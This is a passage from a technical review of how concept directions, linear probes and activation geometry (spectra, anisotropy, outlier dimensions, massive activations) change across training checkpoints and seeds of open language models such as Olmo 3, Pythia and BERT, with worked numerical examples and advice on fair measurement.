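Huang and Cai also tested whether activations improve the predictions. A linear readout of the base model's activations raised the value by 0.07 for the released 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models and by 0.17 to 0.18 for the 32-billion-parameter ones. Readouts from unrelated models gave gains of up to 0.03 to 0.11, so some of this information may not be specific to the lineage. Huang and Cai fit a new readout for each source of activations, so the test does not show whether a direction stayed the same. They also caution that being able to read information from activations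 is not evidence that the model uses it.

Persona vectors from the same Olmo 3 7B run allow a more direct comparison. Moskvoretskii and colleagues followed four traits, and only the sycophancy vector stayed close to its starting position in a two-dimensional map of the vectors. Their test scored how strongly free-form continuations showed a character telling people what they want to hear. It did not measure whether the model changed a verdict, so the two kinds of sycophancy may differ. Still, the direction for a general tendency to please could stay fairly stable while the questions that trigger it change considerably.

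## Changes in the whole activation space: spectrum, norms and outlier dimensions

Training also changes the space in which researchers measure concept directions. Activations grow or shrink, their variance spreads over more or fewer directions, and a few coordinates become far larger than the rest. Any of these changes can make a concept direction look more or less stable than it is.

### How many directions the activations use

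Suppose a researcher runs many texts through a checkpoint, saves one activation per text and subtracts the average. The covariance matrix of these activations has perpendicular eigenvectors, and each eigenvalue λᵢ is the variance along one of them. The list of eigenvalues is called the spectrum. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, summarise it with two numbers. RankMe is an effective number of dimensions, based on the entropy of the spectrum:

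RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is λᵢ divided by the sum of all eigenvalues. If 100 directions have equal variance and the rest have none, RankMe is 100. If one of the 100 holds half of the variance and the other 99 share the rest equally, RankMe is only about 20.

The decay exponent α describes how fast the eigenvalues fall when sorted by size, assuming λᵢ is proportional to i^(−α). The tenth direction has a tenth of the first one's variance when α is 1, and a hundredth when α is 2. A larger α usually goes with a lower RankMe.

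*A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ². This also gives 100 for 100 directions with equal variance, but only about 4 when one of them holds half of the variance. Effective dimensions from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same formula.

### Collapse, expansion and compression

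Li and colleagues computed both numbers for checkpoints of OLMo-2 (1 and 7 billion parameters) and Pythia (160 million to 12 billion), using the last-layer activation of the last token in each of 15,000 web texts. The loss fell almost steadily, but the trend in the geometry reversed twice.

While the learning rate was still ramping up, the activations collapsed onto a few dominant directions. OLMo-2 7B was in this phase at step 1,000, when it produced repetitive text that ignored the context. RankMe then grew two- to threefold. During this expansion, the Pythia models' predictions increasingly matched the frequencies of short word sequences in the training data, most closely near the end of the phase. In the last phase, called compression, variance concentrated along the leading directions again. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, came in this phase.

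Li and colleagues use only plots to show when expansion gave way to compression. They found the same pattern in intermediate layers, so it probably applies to the layers where researchers usually fit probes.

Song and colleagues found a similar sequence in Pythia-1.4B using a different measure, the participation ratio of token activations within single documents. The ratio dropped sharply, recovered, and fell again late in the run. They place the transition from untrained to trained behaviour between steps 256 and 512.

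The number of phases is less certain than the early collapse and recovery. Li and colleagues note that further expansions and compressions may follow, as they seem to late in the OLMo-2 7B run. In their fine-tuning experiments with OLMo-2 1B, longer pretraining was also associated with a higher RankMe, which doesn't fit steady compression at the end of pretraining.

The same three phases appear in a toy model with a linear encoder and a linear classifier, trained by gradient descent. Frequent classes separate first. The space then expands as predictions for those classes become more confident. Rare classes separate last, and because there are fewer dimensions than classes, the model has to reuse directions. Each singular value grows in proportion to its current size, so the strongest directions gain the most. Compression disappears if all classes are equally common or if there are about as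 many dimensions as classes. Language models have skewed token frequencies and far more tokens than dimensions, so the explanation is plausible for them, but a linear model leaves out most of what a transformer does.

The weaker directions still matter after compression. When Li and colleagues removed the ten strongest directions from Pythia-1B, its accuracy on SciQ, a set of four-option science questions, went from 0.838 to 0.849. When they kept only those ten, accuracy fell to 0.225, roughly chance. The weak directions also persist through training. *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers* (2026) reports that the ratio of the smallest singular value in Pythia-1B's last block to that in its embedding layer rose from about 12 at step 1 to 299 at step 50,000, then settled at about 206.

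### What each phase does to a difference of means

None of these studies followed a concept direction, but the effects on one are fairly easy to derive. An estimated difference of means is the true difference plus sampling noise, and the noise is largest along the directions where activations vary most. If the noise dominates, the cosine between two unrelated estimates has a standard deviation of about 1/√(participation ratio).

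That standard deviation is about 0.5 when the participation ratio is 4, and 0.09 when it is 117, where Song and colleagues' trained models settle. That value of 117 describes variation within documents, so it is only a rough guide to variation between test sentences.

During the collapse, the estimated directions for two unrelated concepts can be nearly parallel or nearly opposite because both are mostly noise along the same dominant axis. At this stage, a high cosine similarity between checkpoints is weak evidence that the model has a stable concept.

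Expansion can rotate a concept's direction while the old direction remains usable. Suppose the class means differ by (3, 0), and the model then learns a second cue that makes the difference (3, 3). The cosine between the old and new directions is 0.71. A frozen probe along the first coordinate still works as well as before, but it does not use the new cue.

Compression can make the directions of different concepts more similar. For example, if two concepts have perpendicular directions, (1, 1) and (1, −1), and training triples the first coordinate, the directions become (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine of 0.8. Each has a cosine of 0.89 with its earlier version, so each seems to have drifted only a little, even though the two are no longer close to perpendicular. Procrustes alignment can't undo this change because rotation preserves the angles between directions.

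The spectrum keeps changing after pretraining. In Tülu 3.1, a set of post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Li and colleagues found that RankMe rose during supervised fine-tuning and preference training and fell during reinforcement learning. If Olmo 3 behaves similarly, stretching could account for part of the large shift in its harmfulness directions at supervised fine-tuning. Training on very different data can have a much larger effect. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) reports that further training a language model on time series cut its effective rank on text from about 165 to 25 and worsened its text predictions.

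### Anisotropy

Activations are anisotropic when they crowd into a narrow cone. This is usually measured by the average cosine between the activations of two random tokens, which would be near 0 if activations pointed in all directions equally. Some researchers, including Li and colleagues, also call a centred space anisotropic when its variance is uneven across directions. An offset shared by all activations produces a cone but cancels when a concept direction is computed as a difference of means, whereas uneven variance does not cancel.

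A few coordinates can produce most of the cone. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split the average cosine into one contribution per coordinate for four older models. In two late layers of XLNet, a single coordinate out of 768 contributed more than 99% of the average. In the final layer, that coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. The coordinates that dominated the cosine were not the ones that most affected the models' predictions.

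Anisotropy also varies with depth. It was highest in the middle layers, which researchers probe most often, in every decoder that *The Shape of Learning* (2023) examined, including Pythia-2.8B.

Token frequency is one likely cause of anisotropy. *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing* (2024) describes how training pushes the embeddings of rare tokens away from most hidden states, so that they cluster together regardless of meaning. But *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023) also found strong anisotropy in character-level and speech models, so uneven token frequencies can't be the whole explanation.

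Frequent tokens also tend to move less during training. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) measured how far each token's embedding strayed from its own average position over the checkpoints after warmup. This distance correlated at about −0.5 with log frequency in the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, but the relation was weak or absent in the EuroBERT models, which learn by filling in masked tokens. A concept set built from rare words might therefore drift more than one built from common words, at least in early layers, though the paper did not test concept sets.

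### Outlier dimensions and massive activations

Outlier dimensions are easy to confuse with massive activations. An outlier dimension is a coordinate that is extremely large for most inputs, while a massive activation is an even larger value at a few tokens, usually the first token or a punctuation mark.

Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, count a coordinate as an outlier if its median size is among the top 1% of all activation values in its layer. They found between 4 and 38 in the last layers of eight models. In five of the models, these coordinates steadily promote common tokens such as "the", and the other coordinates have to outweigh them when a rarer word is right. In Pythia-12B, outliers first became numerous around steps 3,000 to 4,000, though many of those early ones did not last:

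| Step | Outlier dimensions | Still outliers at the end | Prediction accuracy | Accuracy with them set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 0 | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| 2,000 | 7 | 3 | 26.4% | 26.5% |
| 3,000 | 22 | 7 | 29.6% | 29.4% |
| 4,000 | 38 | 11 | 31.1% | 30.7% |
| 16,000 | 22 | 9 | 37.6% | 34.3% |
| 64,000 | 21 | 18 | 41.1% | 35.7% |
| 143,000 | 36 | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% |

The set of outlier dimensions kept changing long after the first ones appeared. A researcher who excludes only the outliers found at one checkpoint will therefore miss others at other checkpoints. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) had already linked outliers to token frequency in BERT and RoBERTa, so the connection isn't limited to models that predict the next token.

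Massive activations develop differently. In *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025) tracked them through the training of nine sizes of Pythia and found none at initialisation. They divided the largest activation in each layer by the median. This ratio generally peaked within 60,000 steps and then fell in the first few and last few layers, but it was still rising at the end of training in the middle layers. The highest ratio in the finished models was 83 at 14 million parameters and about 3,200 at 12 billion.

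The ratio of the largest value to the median can keep rising after the largest value begins to shrink, if the median shrinks faster. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) reports a layer where this happened.

They also found that the coordinates involved settle early. In Pythia-410M, the three coordinates that were largest at the end of training had been the top three since about step 4,000. But their share of the squared length of that token's activation kept growing, from 0.55 at step 16,000 to 0.99 at step 143,000.

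Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, limits this growth. McClendon and colleagues resumed training of a 51-million-parameter model from near the peak. The median activation size kept rising without weight decay, but with it fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% when the learning rate fell on its normal schedule. Their measurements suggest that Adam's scaling of updates counteracts the decay and keeps the largest coordinates large, since the raw gradients are far too small to do so.

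A massive activation at the first token should matter little to a probe that reads only the last token, but it can matter a lot when a researcher averages over all tokens. Suppose one coordinate is 1,000 at the first token and close to zero elsewhere. Its average is about 100 in a ten-token sentence and about 91 in an eleven-token sentence. If the positive examples have ten tokens and the negative ones have eleven, their means differ by about 9 in that coordinate only because of length. Song and colleagues avoid this problem by discarding the first few tokens and any others whose activations have unusually large norms.

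### Two unrelated directions with a cosine of 0.92

Consider two vectors that share a coordinate of size 10 and have perpendicular concept parts of length 3:

a = (10, 3, 0)  and  b = (10, 0, 3)

The two vectors have a dot product of 100 and each has a squared length of 109, so their cosine is 100/109, or about 0.92, even though their concept parts are orthogonal.

If a and b represent the same concept at two checkpoints, their cosine is high even though the concept part has turned by 90 degrees. An outlier that appears during training can cause the opposite error. If (0, 3, 0) becomes (10, 3, 0), the cosine is only 0.29, although the concept part hasn't moved.

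Three corrections are common. Centring subtracts the average activation. Standardising also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, as Timkey and van Schijndel recommend. Whitening rescales along the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, so that every direction has a variance of 1 and no two coordinates are correlated. Their effect depends on where the shared coordinate comes from. In the table below, the concept coordinates have a standard deviation of 1 within each class.

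| Source of the shared part | Raw cosine | Centred | Standardised | Whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A constant offset, with a and b as class averages | 0.92 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A coordinate with standard deviation 10, with a and b as differences of means | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| The same variation, spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.10 |
| A coordinate with standard deviation 1, with a and b as differences of means | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

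Centring the activations can't change a difference of means, because the constant offset it removes has already cancelled. In the second row, standardising divides the shared coordinate by 10, giving (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3), whose cosine is 1/10. In the third row, the shared part adds only about 2% to the variance of each coordinate, so standardising has little effect, but whitening still detects the shared part.

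In the last row, the classes differ by ten standard deviations along the shared coordinate. This can happen when every concept's positive examples come from one dataset and its negative examples from another, as in the harmfulness study of Olmo 3. No correction based on within-class variance removes this difference.

Subtracting the average of the concept directions themselves biases the cosines between the remainders toward negative values. With only two directions, the remainders always point in opposite directions, so their cosine is −1. With seven equally long directions whose specific parts are perpendicular, every pair of remainders has a cosine of −1/6.

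However, whitening magnifies the directions with the least variance, which are the hardest to estimate from a small sample, and it needs regularisation when there are fewer texts than dimensions. Whitening each checkpoint separately can also create drift. In the earlier example where only the second coordinate's variance rises, from 1 to 4, the whitened difference of means changes from (1, 1) to (1, 0.5), a cosine of 0.95. It is therefore best to report both raw and whitened cosines, and to apply the same whitening to both checkpoints when their activations are comparable.

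### Longer activations, frozen thresholds and steering

The overall length of the activations also changes. In *Progressive Residual Warmup for Language Model Pretraining* (2026), it rose quickly during the first 20,000 steps of ordinary 1.3-billion-parameter models, especially in the deeper layers. *Learnable Multipliers* (2026) found that the outputs of the attention and feed-forward layers kept growing late in training. Each layer normalises its input, so a longer residual stream hardly affects the computation, and the loss barely constrains its length. Activations can also shrink, as the weight-decay experiments show. The largest values may change differently from the overall length. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) found that the peak value in the Ling-mini models grew by a factor of about 1.34 over the training stages.

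A change of scale can make a frozen probe's threshold inaccurate without affecting how the probe ranks examples. Suppose there are equal numbers of positive and negative examples, with average scores of 3 and 1 and a standard deviation of 0.25 in each class. A threshold of 2 classifies almost every example correctly. If all activations double in length, the averages become 6 and 2. The threshold now equals the negative average, so about half the negatives are misclassified and accuracy falls to about 75%. If the activations instead shrink by half, the averages become 1.5 and 0.5, so nearly every example is classified as negative and accuracy falls to about 50%. AUROC is the same in all three cases.

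The probabilities from a logistic probe also change. When a score rises from 2 to 4 units above the threshold, the probability rises from 0.88 to 0.98, so a monitor can give more extreme probabilities without becoming more accurate.

Dividing all activations by the typical length at their checkpoint corrects a uniform change of scale, which also distorted the comparison of critical noise in OLMo-2 1B. If training lengthens some activations more than others, the ranking of examples can change. For instance, a positive example whose score stays at 3 falls behind a negative one whose score rises from 1 to 4. Dividing each activation by its own length removes this effect but also discards any information the length carried about the concept, as in the toy truth model.

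Two checkpoints can fail to match for reasons other than scale. In Pythia-1B, He and colleagues found that the step-512 unembedding decoded step-256 activations best, and the step-1,000 unembedding decoded step-512 activations best. Both results held after they matched the unembeddings' averages, scales, row lengths or orientations.

Changes in activation length also make steering hard to compare across checkpoints. Adding a vector of length 10 at a right angle to an activation of length 50 turns the activation by about 11 degrees. If activations at a later checkpoint have a length of 150, the same vector turns them by only about 4 degrees. The later model may then look harder to steer even if the same turn has the same effect as before. Scaling the steering vector to a fixed fraction of the typical activation length, as Moskvoretskii and colleagues did, avoids most of this problem. The typical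 length should be a median that leaves out the first token, since one massive activation can inflate an average many times over.

### A stable spectrum can hide a complete rotation

If a rotation Q turns every activation h into Qh, the covariance matrix Σ becomes QΣQᵀ, which has the same eigenvalues, so RankMe, the decay exponent and the participation ratio stay the same. For example, suppose activations in two dimensions have variance 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second. A 90-degree rotation swaps the two variances. The eigenvalues are still 4 and 1, but every concept direction is now perpendicular to its original direction.

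We can learn little about particular directions from a spectrum. Song and colleagues compared eight separately trained models from five architecture families, with widths from 1,536 to 5,120. All eight were in the same small region of the phase diagram and had similar participation ratios. But models of different widths don't have the same coordinates, so a direction from one can't be applied to another without a map between their activation spaces.

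A change in the spectrum rules out a pure rotation, but it doesn't show that a given concept moved, since the stretching could be entirely orthogonal to that concept's direction. To find out, a researcher has to compare the eigenvectors as well as the eigenvalues, for example by measuring what share of the variance at a later checkpoint lies in the space spanned by the 100 highest-variance directions of an earlier one. If that share is low while the spectrum is unchanged, the dominant directions have rotated.

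## Sudden or gradual change: densely sampled checkpoints

Researchers have identified when several abrupt transitions occur in language model training. If concept directions also reorganise then, a probe fitted before a transition could fail soon after it. But the best-documented transitions are sudden changes in a model's capabilities or attention patterns, and neither requires a concept direction to rotate.

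### Induction heads and syntactic attention

An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If "Ada Lovelace" appears early in a text, at the next "Ada" the head attends to "Lovelace" and makes the model more likely to predict it. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022) looked for such heads in 34 transformers during training by testing every head on repeated sequences of random tokens. They also measured how well each model used context by how much lower its loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th.

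That difference rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed level. Induction heads formed and the loss curve showed a visible bump in the same window. When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that induction heads could form more easily, the rise came earlier. It also appeared in one-layer models, which otherwise never show it. The evidence for large models is weaker because those models had only about 15 checkpoints to compare.

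They measured attention and loss, not concept directions. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an induction head can form with little change to the model. It proves that training a simplified transformer stays within 19 dimensions of the parameter space, and in its experiments only three of those accounted for the new head. Concept directions may still move in a real model, which learns many other things at the same time, but the new ability doesn't require them to.

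Other changes in attention are slower. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) found that induction heads in Pythia models strengthened sharply around step 1,000. Function-vector heads, which encode the task that a prompt's examples illustrate, strengthened gradually from about step 16,000 to the end of training.

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) reports a sharp transition in OLMo 1B, where the share of heads that attend mainly to the first token rose from 7% to 70% between neighbouring checkpoints. Those checkpoints are 70,000 steps apart, so a steady increase would look the same. The paper also found that the induction heads present when the induction ability formed overlapped by only about a third with those at the end of training, which suggests that a model can keep an ability while replacing many of the heads that produce it.

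*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) studied BERT, a masked-word model like RoBERTa. Some of BERT's heads learn to attend from one word to a grammatically related one, such as from a noun to its adjective. In all three runs with different seeds, this pattern appeared abruptly during a steep fall in the loss between steps 20,000 and 30,000. Accuracy on a grammar test began to rise soon afterwards. When Chen and colleagues penalised syntactic attention throughout training, the model never acquired the more complex grammatical abilities.

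They measured attention, accuracy and the complexity of the activations, but again no concept direction. To date each break in a curve f, they used

break = the t that maximises [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

which is the point where the slope increases most over a distance Δ. The formula returns a date for any curve, including a perfectly smooth one, so it can't establish that a break exists. The agreement between seeds is better evidence, as is the fact that the breaks remained when they replaced accuracy with continuous scores.

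### Turning subspaces in BERT

Among the older studies, *Subspace Chronicles* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues, 2023) came closest to tracking concept directions. It refitted linear probes for nine tasks, including parts of speech, topic and sentiment, on BERT models with five seeds. A probe for a task with several classes has one vector per class, and these vectors span a subspace. The angles between two such subspaces range from 0 degrees, when they coincide, to 90 degrees, when they are perpendicular.

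By the earliest public checkpoint, at step 20,000, probes for many tasks already performed almost as well as they ever would, so the team trained 29 more early checkpoints per seed. Performance rose most steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, when the subspaces turned by about 45 degrees between neighbouring checkpoints. By the end of training, the angle had fallen to between 5 and 20 degrees, but the subspaces were still moving after performance on several tasks had levelled off.

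These angles cover very different amounts of training, because the early checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart and the late ones, from *The MultiBERTs* (2021), were 100,000 steps apart. The speed therefore fell from 45 degrees per 1,000 steps to between 0.05 and 0.2, a slowdown of at least 225 times. Per doubling of training time, however, the speed hardly fell. It was roughly 45 to 300 degrees early in training and roughly 70 to 270 degrees late.

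The fast early turning has several possible causes. The learning rate was rising for the first 10,000 steps, although Müller-Eberstein and colleagues note that the angles did not strictly follow it. Each probe also took a weighted average of all the layers as input. The layer weights shifted from lower to higher layers during the same period, which can turn the subspace even if no direction moves within any layer. Nine 45-degree turns in the same direction would exceed a full circle, so the turns must have partly cancelled, gone in new directions, or reflected noise in the probes.

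### How spacing creates false breaks

Unevenly spaced checkpoints can make a steady turn look sudden. If a direction turns by 0.5 degrees per 1,000 steps, the cosine similarity between its versions at neighbouring checkpoints is about 1.00 when the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, 0.996 when they are 10,000 apart, and 0.64 when they are 100,000 apart. On a plot that spaces all checkpoints evenly, the drop to 0.64 looks like a sudden change.

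A direction that turns by the same angle with each doubling of training time produces a different illusion. The table compares the two cases for a common sampling scheme, in which the spacing between checkpoints widens at steps 10,000 and 100,000.

| Neighbouring checkpoints | Cosine at 0.5° per 1,000 steps | Cosine at 20° per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 and 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.999 |
| 10,000 and 20,000 | 0.996 | 0.94 |
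| 90,000 and 100,000 | 0.996 | 0.999 |
| 100,000 and 200,000 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| 800,000 and 900,000 | 0.64 | 0.998 |

In the right-hand column, the cosine dips exactly where the spacing changes and then recovers, although nothing happened in the model at those steps.

Pace and colleagues used this spacing for main pretraining in their study of harmfulness directions in Olmo 3. They found a block of similar directions late in pretraining. A constant turn per step can't explain this block, because widely spaced checkpoints would then be the least alike. The block could arise if the direction turned by a constant angle each time the step count doubled. At 20 degrees per doubling, any two directions between steps 300,000 and 900,000 would have a cosine of at least 0.85.

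For the main pretraining of Olmo 3, *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used checkpoints that were even more unevenly spaced, at doubling intervals up to step 1,024,000 and then in a dense cluster at the end. One pair of neighbouring checkpoints is 512,000 steps apart, while another is only 814 steps apart. This spacing suits a study of early learning, but cosines between neighbouring checkpoints would mean little without correcting for the spacing.

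### A fair test for an abrupt change

A fair test starts with evenly spaced checkpoints, or at least converts each angle into a speed. If θ is the angle between the directions at steps s and t, the two natural speeds are

θ / (t − s)  and  θ / ln(t / s)

The speed at which a direction changes can be measured per training step or per unit of log time. A break that appears in only one of these measures may depend on the choice of time scale. The intervals between checkpoints also have to be short. Unrelated directions are about 90 degrees apart however long the model has trained, so the angle measured over a long interval can miss most of the movement.

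Estimation noise distorts a direction's measured speed more when checkpoints are close together. Suppose a direction never moves, but two independent estimates of it have a cosine of 0.95, which is an angle of about 18 degrees. The apparent speed is 18 degrees per 1,000 steps for checkpoints 1,000 steps apart and 0.18 degrees per 1,000 steps for checkpoints 100,000 steps apart. The wider spacing alone makes the direction appear to slow down a hundredfold. Each speed therefore needs a noise band, which a researcher can build by refitting the direction on resampled examples at the same checkpoint.

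The noise band should also include variation from the probe's random seed, measured over several seeds. When Reblitz-Richardson first tracked the directions for six kinds of moral content across OLMo-2 1B checkpoints, their average pairwise cosine jumped between about 0.28 and 0.38, with spikes at multiples of 5,000 steps. The spikes came from the random numbers used to train the probes, in a run that had been resumed in batches. They disappeared when the seed was fixed, but fixing the seed only hides this noise.

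Another useful measurement is whether a direction keeps turning the same way. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) measured this for the small adapter vectors that fine-tuning adds to a model. The measure is the cosine between v(t + 5) − v(t) and v(t − 5) − v(t) for a vector v, ignoring differences too short to be reliable. Steady movement in a straight line gives −1, and a complete reversal gives +1. In a high-dimensional space, random drift would give about 0, and a fixed vector measured with independent noise about 0.5. The measure could therefore help separate real drift from noise in concept directions too.

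The test also needs an unrelated control concept. If the directions for harmfulness and sentence length rotate at the same step, the cause is probably not specific to harmfulness, and Procrustes alignment can show whether the whole space rotated. Measuring every layer helps distinguish a rotated direction from a concept that has moved to a different layer. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) found that, from early in pretraining, OLMo-2 7B's activations encoded the order in which a text mentions people, but how clearly each layer encoded it kept changing until late in pretraining.

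Finally, a real transition should recur in runs with different seeds. Better still, a researcher could change when the transition happens, using the altered architecture of Olsson and colleagues or the attention penalty of Chen and colleagues. If a concept direction then turned earlier or later along with the transition, the two would almost certainly be connected.

### Concept directions during early training

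No study of concept directions meets all these conditions. Reblitz-Richardson's corrected results for the six moral directions come closest because the checkpoints are evenly spaced.

| Step | Mean probe accuracy | Mean cosine between the six directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| 2,000 | 0.87 | 0.31 |
| 5,000 | 0.97 | 0.34 |
| 36,000 | 0.96–0.98 | 0.29 |

The cosine rises quickly for about 2,000 steps and then changes slowly. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model learns the layout of its moral concepts early and refines it later. But noise in the estimated directions also lowers the cosine. If the true cosine were 0.34 from the start, estimates noisy enough to have a split-half cosine of 0.53 at step 1,000 would produce the observed 0.18. Some of the early rise may therefore mean only that the directions became easier to estimate. The measure also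 compares different concepts at the same checkpoint, so it can't detect drift that all the directions share.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors from Olmo 3 checkpoints, which allows the same concept to be compared between checkpoints. Vectors from neighbouring checkpoints had high cosine similarity throughout pretraining, and the largest changes came early. Checkpoints were sampled most densely early on, which should have made the early changes look smaller, so uneven spacing can't explain why the changes shrank later. Noisier early vectors could explain part of the difference.

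The best candidate for an abrupt rotation is the change in feature directions that Ge and colleagues found near step 1,000 in Pythia. Induction heads appear at about the same step, and grammatical accuracy in Pythia-1B jumps in the same period. Because these changes happen together, we can't tell from the timing alone whether induction heads cause concept directions to rotate. It may also be that new directions are forming more than old ones are rotating.

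Evidence that concept directions turn abruptly later in training is weak. The sudden cosine drops in Crystal's emotion directions could come from principal components swapping order, and features in small Pythia models drifted gradually after they formed. In OLMo-1B, Bayazit and colleagues found that grammatical accuracy mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, while the activations kept changing up to 3 trillion. They measured whole activations rather than a single concept, but the result fits slow drift better than a single late break.

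Smooth averages could still hide sudden changes. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) measured the loss separately for groups of similar examples and found sudden improvements that the overall loss curve hid. It measured only performance, but the same problem could affect a direction estimated from mixed examples. If the representations of a few kinds of harmful request change suddenly at different times, the average direction for harmfulness could turn smoothly.

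### Learning-rate decay and mid-training

Another reorganisation may occur at the end of pretraining, because developers often lower the learning rate and change the data together then. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a Tamil-first language model, describes a drop in training loss when the final stage began. The developers had started lowering the learning rate, switched to a new data mix and doubled the context length all at once, and they note that the loss curve can't separate the three effects.

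A falling learning rate should by itself make concept directions change more slowly. *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay* (2026) reports that weight updates were much larger while the learning rate was constant than while it was falling, but a small change in the weights can still matter for a particular concept. *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025) examined whether internal features improved as the rate fell, but the results were inconclusive.

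Ashoff and Rodu (2026), in *Semantic Alignment of AI Models*, examined activations for words in example sentences at 15 pretraining and 15 mid-training checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B. They used a topological method that ignores rotations to compare how the words clustered. The clustering varied irregularly during main pretraining. In mid-training, which Ai2 ran three times from the same starting point, it varied while the learning rate was high and converged as the rate fell to zero. This suggests the representation settles, but every concept direction could have rotated without affecting the result.

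Refitted truth probes in Olmo 3 also improve across this boundary, but *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* gives no measurements from within mid-training, so it is unclear whether the improvement was sudden or gradual.

Training three copies of one checkpoint would separate the effects of the new data from those of a falling learning rate. One copy would continue on the old data with a falling rate, another would switch to the new data at a constant rate, and a third would switch to the new data with a falling rate. Researchers can already look for a turn before running this experiment, using the public mid-training checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, which run from step 1,000 to about step 47,600.

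## Comparing checkpoints of one run with runs from different seeds

Two checkpoints of the same run share their starting weights and every update up to the earlier checkpoint. The seed sets the random starting weights and the order of the training data, so runs with different seeds share neither the weights nor the updates. Comparing checkpoints with seeds helps explain why a concept's direction stays stable during training. The data and architecture might favor the same direction in every run. Or the starting weights might set the direction by chance, and changing it later might do little to reduce the loss.

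Suppose that truth lies along (1, 0) and sentiment along (0.6, 0.8) in run A, while in run B they lie along (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6). The cosine between truth and sentiment is 0.6 in both runs, but the cosine between the two truth directions is 0. A truth probe from run A must be rotated by 90 degrees to work in run B, and the same rotation makes the sentiment probe work too. If real seeds behave like this while checkpoints of one run share coordinates, each run has its own orientation, and only the relations between concepts are common to all runs. This is plausible in theory because rotating the residual stream leaves a model's function nearly unchanged.

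### Ten seeds for each of five Pythia sizes

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is the main resource for comparing seeds. It adds 45 training runs to Pythia, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Including the original runs, there are ten seeds per size. The new runs provide about 7,000 checkpoints, saved at the same training steps as the original ones.

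Most models of the same size trained from different seeds reached similar accuracy, but they often chose different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical answers. From about step 10,000 onward, kappa between a run with a new seed and the original run was about 0.5. For questions with four equally popular options, this means the two runs gave the same answer 62.5% of the time. Agreement between a checkpoint and the final checkpoint of its own run was also about 0.5 at step 10,000, but it kept rising, so late checkpoints agreed with their own final model more than runs from different seeds agreed with each other.

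The team also refitted probes for seven tasks, including parts of speech, sentiment and topic, using the method that Müller-Eberstein and colleagues had applied to BERT. Scores began to improve around step 1,000, rose quickly until step 10,000, and then mostly levelled off. The angle between the probe subspaces of consecutive checkpoints stayed high until about step 10,000 and then fell to about 20 degrees by the end of training. These curves were similar for all seeds, and their correlations between model sizes averaged 0.94 to 0.99.

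The measurements by Van der Wal and colleagues support the claim that runs with different seeds learn the same information on the same schedule, but not their broader conclusion that representations remain similar across seeds. They measured angles only between checkpoints of the same run, so ten runs could have mutually perpendicular sentiment subspaces and still produce identical curves.

To look for training phases, the team computed summary statistics of the weights at each checkpoint and fitted a hidden Markov model to these statistics, sorting the checkpoints into a small number of states. Most runs passed through five states in order and at similar times. For models with 160 million parameters, the transitions came at about steps 2,000, 18,000, 61,000 and 100,000, with a spread between seeds of at most 1,600 steps.

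Seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model were the only clear outliers among the 50 runs. Both had loss spikes and finished with unusually low accuracy. They also moved between states in an abnormal order, starting long before their accuracy fell. This would not have worked as an early warning, because reliable predictions of final accuracy needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps. A study of concept directions should analyse these two runs separately, since a direction that looks unstable in them may only reflect the failed training. They would also be useful for testing whether a loss spike rotates concept directions.

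### Moving a feature dictionary between seeds

*PolyPythias* leaves open whether two seeds share coordinates. *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, by the independent researcher Jordan McCann, tests this with nine Pythia-70m models trained from different seeds. In the main test, McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on the seed 1 model and applied it unchanged to the other eight at seven points in the residual stream.

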